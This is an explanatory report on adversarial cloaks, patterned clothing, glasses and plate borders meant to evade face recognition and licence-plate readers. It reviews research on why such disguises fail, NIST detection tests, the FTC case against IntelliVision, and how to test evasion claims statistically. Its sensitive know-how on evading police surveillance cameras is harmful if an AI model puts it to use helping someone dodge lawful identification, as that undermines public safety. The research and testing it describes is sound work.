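*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that no cloak could protect people for long, because of the order in which the two sides act.

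A user has to alter, or "cloak", her photograph before she posts it, and she can't change a copy that a company has already taken. The company can change its recognition software whenever it likes. Because faces change slowly, a model that learns a face from pictures taken at the age of 20 can still recognise the person at 30. The cloak must therefore defeat every model the company uses in those ten years, including any invented after she posted the picture. If one model resists the cloak, the company can apply it to all the photographs it has stored.

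Suppose the company updates its software once a year, and each update has an independent 20% chance of defeating a particular cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after ten updates is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that better cloaks would protect only new photographs, and that the company could ignore those and keep using the old ones.

The company can also test more easily than the user can. Anyone can download Fawkes, so the company can cloak as many photographs as it wants and check whether its software still recognises the faces. The user cannot access the company's system and never finds out whether her cloak worked. Somebody who buys patterned glasses has much the same problem.

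### Retraining, or just waiting

The researchers tested two ways a company could undo a cloak. In most experiments, they cloaked all the stored photographs of one of 530 celebrities, left the other celebrities' photographs unchanged, and counted how often the software failed to identify that person in new, unaltered pictures. They repeated each experiment with 20 different people.

The first method was to retrain the recognition software. The team ran the cloaking programs on photographs of 265 other celebrities and trained an existing model to give similar embeddings to the plain and cloaked pictures of each person. Before this training, the model got 55% to 77% of the new pictures of cloaked users wrong, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards it made no more mistakes on cloaked users than on the average person. The researchers only had to run the public programs, not study how they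 worked.

The second method was to switch to a different model that nobody had prepared for cloaks. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one of the models tested, the one its developers had used to compute the cloaks. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted and also worked on several older models, but it failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model published that March. It also failed against a recogniser the team built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. LowKey did mislead MagFace, and it raised the CLIP recogniser's error rate to 16%, about twice the normal rate.

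Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present these failures as evidence that cloaks become less effective over time, but the dates only partly support this. MagFace and CLIP both came out before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. For these tools, the results mainly show that a cloak may fail against a model it wasn't designed to fool, even one that already exists.

Their better evidence on ageing comes from an experiment with ordinary pictures of objects. They altered the pictures to fool four models that were among the best in 2015, then tested them on later models. A model from December 2015 correctly classified 8% of the altered pictures and 76% of the originals. For a model from October 2020, the figures were 57% and 83%. Newer models were generally more accurate, but they improved far more on the altered pictures than on the originals.

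Users can't easily regain protection after a cloak fails. The updated version of Fawkes had completely defeated one model, but that model's error rate was only 6% when half of someone's photographs had the first version and half had the update. A single uncloaked photograph also greatly reduced the protection. Shan and colleagues had already found in their own tests that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's pictures were uncloaked. Most adults had uncloaked photographs online before Fawkes existed, and a company could use those.

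Cloaking would not help the woman on a police watchlist if the police took the stored photograph themselves. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Fawkes would be less effective against agencies with legal access to pictures of faces.

Cloaking may even attract attention. The researchers trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It detected 99.8% of the pictures cloaked with LowKey or the strongest version of Fawkes, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs, and the police could use it to look for people trying to hide.

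Models that resist cloaks are less accurate on ordinary faces, which could discourage companies from using them. The team avoided this loss of accuracy by using MagFace first and consulting a more resistant model only when MagFace wasn't confident, which happened with fewer than 2% of uncloaked pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

These experiments all used openly published models and neat, pre-cropped photographs, with only one cloaked user at a time. They show what a company could do to its software, but not whether Amazon or any other company has done it.

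### What happened to Fawkes

There is some evidence that Microsoft trained Azure against Fawkes a few months before Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their paper. NDTV quotes Emily Wenger, one of Fawkes's developers, as saying that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust" to the team's cloaked images. BGR reports that the developers saw evidence of this training in early 2021 and quickly updated Fawkes. This account comes from the developers, and neither article gives Microsoft's explanation. If their account is right, the update helped people who cloaked new photographs but couldn't change those already posted.

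The developers don't appear to have published a direct reply to the retraining argument. In their original paper, they wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and that they expected cloaks to keep pace as recognition improved. Ben Zhao, another of the developers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department in 2020 that there might be short-term countermeasures, but that tools like Fawkes would matter in the long run. Zhao expected countermeasures to be temporary, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument implies that a countermeasure that works against a posted photograph will keep working against it.

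The developers last updated Fawkes in May 2022, but BGR was still recommending it in early 2026. BGR said it was unclear whether the program works against current software, and suggested testing it by giving a chatbot the original photograph and the cloaked copy and asking whether they show the same person.

A user would learn very little from that test. The two pictures show the same clothes, pose and background, so a chatbot could match them without recognising the face. Cloaking is also meant to prevent a match between a cloaked photograph and a different, unaltered one. A fair test would store the cloaked pictures in a face-recognition system and then search with a new photograph of the user, as both research groups did. Even a good result would apply only to that system on the day of the test.

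### Why a defence needs an adaptive test

When someone wears a pattern in front of a camera, the operator has already chosen the software, and an attacker who can study that software can design the pattern around it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours the attacker. A defence therefore needs an adaptive test, in which the tester knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack to it.

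In the LowKey experiments, Cherepanova and colleagues tried blurring every picture slightly before recognition, as an operator might do to remove small alterations. Blurring defeated the cloaks they had computed without allowing for it. That test alone would have made blurring look like a good defence, but the cloaks worked again when the researchers allowed for blur while computing them.

Face++ claimed to be extremely robust against adversarial masks and makeup, according to Shan and colleagues. In the first Fawkes test, none of the ordinary cloaks worked against it, but the robust cloaks worked every time.

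Research on defences has a long record of such reversals. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attackers normally use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's score. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding random steps, so the usual attacks failed even though the model's underlying errors remained. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

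Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of these defences had tried to run adaptive tests, but their attacks were too weak. Designers have a conflict of interest because a stronger attack makes their own defence look worse. Tramèr and Carlini also worked on the study of Fawkes and LowKey, where they were equally suspicious of tools meant to protect the public.

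Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared glasses still evaded a recognition model trained to resist adversarial rectangles in 97% of attempts. In 2025, the printed shirt and trousers described in the section on clothing got past several defences for person detectors.

A defence that fails an adaptive test may still stop most people. Someone who orders printed glasses online can't redesign them after the operator changes the software. An operator could therefore be right to claim that a defence stops the products now on sale, even if a researcher with access to the model could break it within days.

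### NIST's test of software that looks for disguises

Some operators add presentation attack detection, software that looks for masks, photographs or other objects shown to a camera to deceive it. The software can do this without identifying the person, and at a staffed gate it only has to alert a guard.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) at NIST ran the largest public comparison, reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. They tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of people who were not attempting an attack. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion.

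The table gives the share of attack pictures that the best algorithm for each type of object missed when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine faces.

| What the person presented | Missed, evasion | Missed, impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | Not included |
| Printed photograph or tablet screen | 0.9% | 0% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 6% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 0% |
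| Undisclosed object, "type 4" | 62% | 13% |
| Other undisclosed objects | 0% to 14% | 1.2% to 7% |

On type 4, the best algorithm for detecting evasion missed nearly two thirds of the pictures. Ngan and colleagues didn't disclose what six of the nine types were, partly so that developers wouldn't tune their software to them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether type 4 is makeup, glasses or something else.

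Algorithms generally did worse on evasion than on impersonation, even with the same pictures. Part of the gap in the table may arise because one column shows the best of 27 algorithms and the other shows the best of 82.

The table also makes the technology look better than any single product would perform, because the best algorithm differed from row to row. A Rank One product was best on protective masks and an Onfido product on silicone masks. However, Ngan and colleagues found that combining four algorithms usually beat the best single one.

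The software missed few photographs when the edge of the paper or tablet and the person's hands were in view. When cropping removed these, every algorithm did worse, some much worse. Many had probably learned to rely on hands and edges as well as signs of a flat picture.

NIST's test also used objects that were already publicly documented, so developers could prepare for them, and nobody adapted the objects to get past a particular algorithm. Someone who did so would probably succeed more often.

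The results apply best to gates, passport offices and people opening accounts from home, because the subjects in NIST's pictures cooperated, kept a neutral expression and were roughly centred in the frame. On a busy street, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 100 mistaken alerts for every 10,000 passers-by. To catch 99% of type 4 attacks, the best algorithm had to flag 19% of genuine faces, which would mean about 1,900 mistaken alerts in the same crowd. Street systems may also have little use for an alarm about medical masks, because software updates since 2020 let many products recognise masked faces directly.

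NIST tested only software that examines an existing picture. The results don't apply to methods that use extra sensors or ask the person to turn their head, as a phone or door lock can.

### The case against IntelliVision

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face-recognition software is used in home security systems and smart-home touch panels. IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. It also said its anti-spoofing technology (also called presentation attack detection) ensured that a photo or video couldn't trick the system.

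The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for these claims. It also alleged that the company trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, instead of the millions of faces it advertised, and used technology to create variants of those images. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the software was outside the top 100 for accuracy in NIST's tests.

IntelliVision settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without "competent and reliable testing" to support them. It became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Each violation can cost the company up to $51,744.

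The FTC complained that IntelliVision hadn't done enough to find out whether a photograph could fool its software, though its announcement doesn't say that anyone had fooled it that way. Four of the algorithms in NIST's impersonation test detected all 1,417 pictures of photographs and screens, but even that result wouldn't justify claiming that a photograph can't trick the system. An algorithm that misses one attack in 500 would still have about a 6% chance of detecting all of 1,417 independent attempts, and some of the four did worse when the edges of the photograph or screen were out of view.

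## From laboratory result to street, and how to test a claim

No order like the one against IntelliVision applies to people who sell adversarial shirts or publish plate frames, but a buyer could reasonably ask them for reliable tests too. In the experiments described so far, most of the objects worked much less well when a single condition changed, which suggests the conditions a test would have to cover.

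### Where the effects disappeared

Each row of the table gives one such change. "Measured" means somebody counted results before and after the change. "Inferred" means the loss follows from how recognition systems work, but nobody has measured it.

| Object | Before the change | What changed | After the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned T-shirt | Evaded YOLOv2 in 74% of frames | Printing and filming | 57% | Measured |
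| Patterned T-shirt | Evaded its target detector in 61% to 74% of frames | Unseen model | 10% to 13% | Measured, in image files |
| Camouflage outfit | Evaded detection in 95.9% of images at 3 metres | Distance of 9 metres | 60.8% | Measured, in simulation |
| Plate border | Cut correct reads by 72.5% | Printing, distance and light | Cut of 49.2% overall; 35% more correct reads under flash | Measured |
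| Altered photographs | About 100% escaped a match | Preprocessing by another face detector | As low as 22% | Measured, in image files |
| 2016 glasses, one wearer | Impersonation in 88% of pictures | Threshold of 0.85 | 48% | Measured |
| Pattern on a phone screen | Average similarity of 0.755 to 0.804 on Face++ | Unknown threshold | A match at 0.70, none at 0.85 | Inferred |
| Forehead patch | ArcFace wrong in about two thirds of frames | Many frames | Probably recognised on many walks | Inferred |
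| Car wrap | No trigger with body and windows covered | Windows and other cues left in view | Camera detected the car | Observed on one camera; the role of the wheels is inferred |
| Patterned jumper | YOLO reported animals | Uncovered face | Face recognition should work as usual | Inferred |
| Snood with lines | Software named the wearer in 18% of videos | Newer software | 76% | Measured |
| Medical mask | Best software missed about 5% | Software updates | 0.60% | Measured, at different thresholds |

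The T-shirt lost about a quarter of its success rate when it was printed and filmed, and the plate border lost about a third. The Luxembourg face paint lost much more of its effect from simulation to real skin, although the two tests used different people and photographs.

Changing the software usually weakened an attack more than printing it did. The T-shirt patterns lost about four fifths of their effect on a detector they weren't designed for. The altered photographs lost nearly as much when only the face detector that runs before the recogniser changed. Newer patterns, such as the one on the camouflage outfit, seem to keep more of their effect on other software. Anyone deciding whether to trust a product should therefore ask which software it worked on before asking how well the pattern prints.

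*APRICOT*, a 2020 collection of photographs of printed patches, reports something similar for patches aimed at object detectors. Making patches that stayed effective in uncontrolled settings was "highly challenging", though some worked even on models that the people who made them couldn't inspect.

No study has measured all of these losses on one object. If filming reduces the T-shirt's effect on an unseen detector by the same proportion as it did on YOLOv2, the 10% to 13% becomes 8% to 10% of frames, within a few metres of the camera. That is a guess based on two separate measurements, and the real figure could easily be higher or lower.

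The inferred losses mostly depend on the operator's settings, which researchers outside the company or police force can't see. Cost is another reason so much of the evidence is limited to image files. *REAP* (2023), a test collection with over 14,000 traffic signs, calls real-world evaluation "exceptionally costly" and synthetic pictures unrealistic. As a compromise, it digitally adds patches to real street photographs and adjusts them for angle and light. This keeps the real scene but leaves out the printer, the operator's camera and the threshold.

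Street conditions can also help the wearer. A bigger database made the safety goggles more effective, a camera mounted high up made even bare faces hard to recognise, and a strict threshold turns a modest drop in similarity into a missed match. So simply lowering a laboratory rate is the wrong way to estimate the rate on the street.

### Ten frames

Most of the published rates count single frames, but a camera films many frames of each passer-by. If a shirt evades detection in a share *q* of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, its chance of evading all *n* frames is

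$$P = q^n$$

The T-shirt evaded detection in 57% of filmed frames. Its chance of evading detection in all ten of ten frames, if they are independent, is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%, roughly one walk in 280. To do so on nine walks out of ten, a shirt would need to evade detection in about 99% of single frames.

Real frames aren't independent. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian moves perhaps 14 centimetres between frames, so the folds in the shirt, the light and the angle hardly change. A detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next too, so the chance that it misses her for the whole walk is higher than 0.4%.

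How much more likely depends on how strongly the frames resemble each other. Suppose the shirt evades 90% of frames on half of all walks, when the light and the angle suit it, and 24% on the other half. The average is still 57%. But the chance of evading all ten frames is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90)^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.24)^{10} \approx 17\%$$

If all ten frames always gave the same result, the chance of evading detection in all ten would be 57%. The per-frame evasion rate alone is therefore consistent with any chance between 0.4% and 57%. Researchers could settle this with videos they already have by reporting, for each video, whether the detector ever found the wearer.

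The operator's rule for raising an alert also matters. Some systems may wait for several detections before they react, to avoid false alarms. If a system needs three detections in ten independent frames, the same shirt avoids an alert about 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% if one detection is enough. Testing the detector alone would not show which figure applies.

### How often face recognition misses people anyway

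Cameras also miss people who wear no disguise, so a product's results have to be compared with how often the camera fails without it. Two tests of Corsight's software for live face recognition in Britain, run at the same threshold, gave very different results.

The National Physical Laboratory found that Apollo 4 missed about 11% of passes at a threshold of 55. University of Cambridge researchers tested the Corsight system that Essex Police uses, also at 55. They had 188 actors walk past police cameras on marked vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, which means it missed about half.

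It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The laboratory replayed video from police cameras in London and Cardiff, while the Cambridge team used Essex's own cameras on the street. These accounts of the Cambridge test don't give a software version. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that both studies found an effect of environmental conditions, which could explain part of the gap. A small change of threshold couldn't, because the laboratory calculated that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would raise identifications by only 1.7%. A data ethics committee that advises the force noted that the studies "returned differing results and recommendations", according to minutes published by ecda, the county's data analytics centre.

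Neither figure necessarily describes the system now in use. Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, and the supplier later told the force that it had changed the algorithm to reduce differences between demographic groups. The force resumed using the cameras in April 2026, according to Biometric Update.

The gap matters for anyone testing a disguise. A woman on the watchlist who wore a useless scarf would have had about a one in nine chance of passing the laboratory's cameras without an alert. In Chelmsford her chance would have been about even, and she might well have wrongly concluded that the scarf worked.

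Police records of ordinary deployments can't show which rate is right, because they don't count people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 76 deployments in Essex, with 2,586,230 faces seen, 350 positive alerts and four false ones. With 350 correct alerts, the system would have missed about 43 people on the watchlist if it finds 89% of those who walk past, or about 340 if it finds 50.7%.

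False alerts are rare in these tests. The laboratory estimated that the Corsight system, with a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, gives one false alert for every 5,700 people who pass the camera. Computer Weekly reports one in 6,000 for NEC's software, with a watchlist of 10,000 and its own threshold of 0.6. Such strict thresholds are one reason the systems miss people who are on the watchlist.

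### The 29% from Roseville

The best-known error rate for plate readers comes from Roseville, California, where police reviewed 1,427 Flock camera alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies. They reported that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. Jalopnik wrote that the cameras "only read plates correctly 29% of the time", but the police figure is the share of these alerts that were correct, not the share of all plates read correctly.

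The 29% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. The two shares can differ widely because the police are looking for very few of the cars on the road. Suppose a million cars pass a camera that reads 98% of plates correctly, and 100 of those cars are on the wanted list. The camera produces 98 correct alerts. It also misreads about 20,000 other plates, and if one in a hundred of those misreadings matches an entry on the list, it produces 200 false alerts. Only about a third of its alerts are then correct.

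A single car can also trigger many alerts. The Roseville cameras kept reading an 8 on one resident's plate as a 9 and flagging the car, and officers learned to ignore it, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

The Roseville figure therefore doesn't show how often a Flock camera would miss an undecorated Toyota Yaris, and it gives no reason to think that the car wrap's result was an ordinary failure. Several other alarming percentages have the same limit. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that University of Essex researchers found only eight of 42 matches correct in six Metropolitan Police trials. That is also a share of matches, so it doesn't measure how often the cameras missed wanted people.

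A tester of wraps or plate frames needs to know the share of passing plates that the camera misses or misreads. Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93% of plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Jalopnik has seen claims from 93% to 99%. These are the seller's own figures, and no independent miss rate for a deployed plate reader appears to be public. The Roseville records include vehicles that the cameras missed, according to Carscoops (2026), but the published accounts don't give a miss rate.

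One town's rate might not apply to another. Flock attributed Roseville's misreads partly to older hardware and to cameras mounted higher and further from the traffic than it recommends.

If the 93% figure is roughly right, the camera would misread a bare plate about once in 14 passes. Dirt and ordinary plate holders also cause misreads, according to the Institute for Justice. A test of a patterned plate frame should therefore include a plain frame for comparison.

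A misread plate may also still trigger an alert. An exact lookup fails when one character is wrong, but some police forces don't want exact lookups. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes an explanation that officers want an alert if "any of the characters" on their list "get read", because they sometimes have only part of a plate. With that setting, a border that changes two characters could still produce an alert.

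A plate cover could also cause a false alert. The Institute for Justice lists a case from York County, South Carolina, in which a Flock camera misread one character and flagged an innocent driver's car as stolen. Officers detained the driver at gunpoint. The sheriff's office blamed the misread on a tinted plate cover.

### What a sound test needs

The National Physical Laboratory wasn't testing disguises, but its method would need only a few changes to test one. The laboratory named the product and version, Corsight Apollo 4, so readers know what the results apply to and that they might no longer hold after an update.

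The laboratory also settled its method early. It agreed the test plan in April 2022, and the surviving filming dates are from that July (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). It chose its level of statistical significance before analysing any data. Making these decisions first prevents testers from choosing a definition of success to suit the results.

A disguise's success should be defined by what the operator has at the end, not by a lower score in one frame. For a face, success could mean no correct alert during the whole walk. For a car, it could mean no log entry under the plate number, colour or body type.

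The laboratory hired actors and recruited police cadets, took a custody-style photograph of each, and sent them into the crowd at five real police deployments. Their photographs weren't on the watchlist that the police were using that day, so the test didn't cause alerts for officers to chase. The laboratory saved the video from the police cameras and later searched it against its own list of volunteers and custody pictures.

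Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and was told to have it scanned for each of ten walks. A system's log contains only the people it recognised, so counting the misses requires a separate record of who walked past and when. Tests on cars need a similar record, which a tester could make by writing down the time of each pass or filming the road with a second camera.

The volunteers had to walk normally and not look down at their phones on the way to the camera. This instruction would matter even more when testing a disguise, because someone wearing conspicuous glasses may lower their head without noticing.

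The main addition would be a comparison in which each person or car passes the camera with and without the product, in random order and on the same day. The laboratory's recognition rate varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, so a tester who filmed bare faces on one day and disguised ones on another could find a nine-point difference caused only by the change of day. Distances should match too. Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed their plate from the same grid of positions with and without the border, which was essential because their software often failed to find the bare plate from far away.

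Testing a plain version of the product as well shows how much of the effect comes from the pattern. Suppose a tester drives a car past a camera 40 times under each of three conditions, and the camera records it 37 times with no film, 30 times with plain black film and 12 times with patterned film. A buyer mainly cares about the drop from 37 to 12. But black film alone accounts for seven of the 25 lost recordings, so the maker can credit the pattern with only the other 18, a difference of 45 percentage points. With so few passes, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 25 to 65 points.

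The passes should also cover the conditions in which people would use the product, including night, rain, several distances and infrared lamps. A maker who has tested a frame only in full sun has evidence only for that condition.

Finally, the tester needs the operator's threshold and access to the log, including the scores. When a product prevents detection, the scores show how far the operator would have to lower the threshold to undo its effect.

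Saved video can also be reused to test other software. The laboratory first used its 2022 footage to test NEC's software, and later to test Corsight's. A consumer group could film people in glasses, scarves and makeup once, and replay the footage whenever a company updates its software. It would still need some live tests, because a replay can't show how a different camera would have exposed the picture.

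### How many passes

Consider a plate camera that misses 10% of plain cars. A driver puts a useless wrap on her car, passes the camera once, and finds no record. This would happen one time in ten without the wrap. If ten people each test a useless product once, the chance that at least one of them gets a miss is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

That person would have a genuine video of a camera failing to record the car.

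One miss is still some evidence. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a perfect wrap, and a 95% chance of a useless one, should now put the chance of a perfect wrap at

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 34\%$$

A second miss would raise it to 84% and a third to 98%, if the passes are independent. Three passes at the same time of day, in the same lane and light, aren't fully independent. If low sun caused the first miss, it may cause the other two.

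Now suppose that the car passes ten times and the camera never detects it. It is tempting to conclude that the detection rate is zero, but a camera that detects the wrapped car on a quarter of passes would also miss it ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The usual upper bound is the rate *p* at which ten misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 26\%$$

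So ten passes without a detection are still consistent with a detection rate of up to 26%. At that rate, a driver who passes five cameras on the way to work has a 78% chance of appearing in at least one log. To show with the same confidence that the camera detects the car on less than 5% of passes, a tester needs 59 passes without a detection, or 299 to show that the rate is less than 1%.

Most products won't be perfect, and a partial effect takes more passes to detect. If a system recognises bare faces on 89% of passes and a pair of glasses cuts this to 60%, a test needs about 35 passes with the glasses and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Where the system recognises only 51% of bare faces, as in Chelmsford, the same proportional cut would reduce this to 34%, and a test would need about 140 passes of each kind for the same chance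 of detecting it.

These numbers are also valid only if the passes are independent, and they would be misleading if one person made all 140. Some faces are much harder to recognise than others, so a buyer learns more from 14 people walking past ten times each than from one person walking past 140 times.

The third example is noRecognition's best result on the surveillance camera's detector, which missed people in 148 of 240 simulated trials. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is approximately

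$$0.617 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.617 \times 0.383}{240}}$$

or about 55% to 68%. It applies only to the simulated people, angles and garments in those trials. More simulated trials would narrow the interval, but wouldn't say anything about rain, a crease in the fabric or a different camera.

The interval may be too narrow even for the simulation. hamradio.my describes tests from several angles and in several poses, so the 240 trials probably include the same people more than once. If they carry only as much information as 40 independent trials, the interval widens to 47–77%.

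Subtracting a control also adds uncertainty. If black clothing had caused 24 misses in another 240 independent trials, the pattern's own contribution would be about 52 percentage points, with an interval from 44 to 59.

### The best of a thousand patterns

All of these intervals are valid only if the tester chose the pattern before seeing its score. But people who design patterns by computer usually generate many, score them all and report the best.

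Suppose a program makes 1,000 patterns, each of which would evade a detector 50% of the time in the long run, and tests each one in 240 trials. Luck alone will spread the scores, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will usually be a little more than three standard errors above the average, at about 60%. With a million patterns, it would be about 66%. The top-scoring pattern is no better than the others, and would probably score about 50% in a new test.

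This calculation doesn't show that noRecognition's 61.7% is luck, because the project's patterns surely differ in quality and a search finds better ones as well as luckier ones. But Bitdefender puts the project at 31 million tests, and the best score from a search that large probably contains some luck. The project scores its patterns on new people, which stops a pattern from succeeding only because it suits particular bodies. Some luck remains, though, if the project picks the winner by its score on those same people.

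Researchers can make the same mistake without generating extra patterns. Sharif's group drew new impersonation targets when the first ones proved too hard, and Petrelli's group reported the best of 54 software combinations for each disguise. Kalidasu and Ganapathy put their best-light results in the abstract. All three disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

Statistical tests have the same weakness. The National Physical Laboratory warns that running many tests at the 5% level makes a false finding more likely. If someone tests 20 useless products at that level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

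A cheap remedy is for the maker to pick one pattern, print it, and put it through a final test with new people, new passes and a number of trials fixed in advance. The label should give the rate from that test, even if the pattern did better in the search.

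## Why untested claims spread

A maker who put one pattern through such a final test could print an accurate result on the label, but might not sell more shirts because of it. Customers rarely find out whether the shirt works, so they can't reward the maker who tested it. Untested claims also spread for other reasons, some supported by published evidence and others only plausible.

### No news of a failure

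A police camera doesn't signal to a pedestrian that it has matched her face, and most pedestrians aren't on a watchlist. In the 76 Essex deployments, the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces and produced 354 alerts, correct or false, which is about one for every 7,300 faces. At that rate, if a thousand ordinary people each walked past the cameras once in a scarf that didn't affect recognition, the chance that none of them set off an alert would be about 87%. All thousand could then truthfully write in reviews that they wore the scarf past police cameras and nothing happened.

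Drivers may learn even less, because a plate reader stores its records for later searches. In *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026), Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project says police can now look up where anybody was at a given time. A driver whose plate frame failed might hear about it weeks later, when an officer called. Even then, she might not know whether a camera, her phone or a neighbour had revealed where she had been.

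A home security camera does give feedback, because it can alert its owner when it detects somebody. A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* used an Imou camera to test products from several small labels. She walked in front of it unprotected and then wearing each product. She triggered no alert in any of the garments from two of the labels, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing. Infrared-blocking glasses from Reflectacles didn't prevent the alert, but they did stop her iPhone from recognising her.

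The garments then failed against another program, which estimates body pose. Someone who had tried them only on the Imou camera would have concluded that they worked. Neither program identifies faces. The review also doesn't say how many passes were made or give a result for an ordinary loud shirt, so the reader can't tell how much the patterns contributed. Still, a buyer testing at home can get only about as much feedback as this.

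### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists call something a credence good when customers can't fully judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city as standard examples. A driver whose car runs again after a repair knows that the mechanic did enough, but not whether he also replaced parts that were fine.

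*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models two competing repair shops and proves that competition never eliminates fraud in that model. It also cites evidence that customers who know more get better treatment. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. In Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who knew less about the best route.

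The comparison with an anti-recognition scarf is only partly right. In Darby and Karni's cases, the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Chiu and Karni call that combination crucial, but nobody diagnoses a scarf buyer's problem. The driver also wonders whether the repair was necessary, whereas the wearer wonders whether the scarf was enough. But in both cases the customer learns little from using what they bought, so a bad scarf attracts few complaints.

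A related argument explains why good products may disappear from such a market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered used cars whose quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale could leave both of them better off. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at one price, *p*. At that price, owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. The most a buyer will pay is therefore

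$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3}{4}\,p$$

This is less than *p* whatever the price, so nobody sells a car.

Patterned shirts do sell, partly because a shirt that fails to fool a camera is still a shirt. Suppose that an untested shirt costs £30 to make. Another maker tests and redesigns hers until it works, which brings her cost to £50. Buyers would pay £80 for a shirt that works and £40 for one that only looks striking. If one shirt in ten works and buyers know this but can't tell which, they will pay

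$$0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 40 = 44$$

pounds. The careful maker would lose £6 on every shirt, so she gives up. The price falls to £40, and the others still earn £10 a shirt.

Even when buyers are enthusiastic, a maker earns more by skipping the tests. If buyers believe that half the shirts work, they will pay £60 for one. At that price, a careful maker earns £10 a shirt and a maker who skips the tests earns £30.

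Akerlof wrote that dishonest dealing tends to drive honest dealing out of a market. Untested claims about adversarial clothing can have the same effect even if no one is dishonest. The used-car sellers in Akerlof's example know which cars are bad, but a maker who has never properly tested a shirt may sincerely believe it works and know little more about it than the customer does.

In Akerlof's account, merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee them can make a profit. A guarantee is evidence of a used car's quality because the buyer notices if the car breaks down. But a money-back guarantee on a scarf that doesn't defeat face recognition would cost the seller almost nothing, because few customers would ever find out.

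This explanation fits the market, but it is an inference. Testing it would require comparing products' prices with how well they work. Prices in Mozilla's review ranged from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment, but the review doesn't show whether the expensive products worked better.

### What testers can't reach

A consumer group could give buyers the information they lack, but it would need the operator's threshold and log, and most researchers have neither. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) designed their plate border for this situation, assuming that the attacker has no access to the operator's software or hardware during the attack.

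They also required the border to be legal on the road in Texas. Such rules restrict which products researchers can test outside a laboratory, because they risk the same penalties as any other driver if they drive past a police camera with an illegal plate cover. Rules on car wraps can matter too. According to Centrum.cz, a Czech owner must register a change of a car's colour within ten days, and breaking the rules on plates and window film can lead to a ban on driving the car any further.

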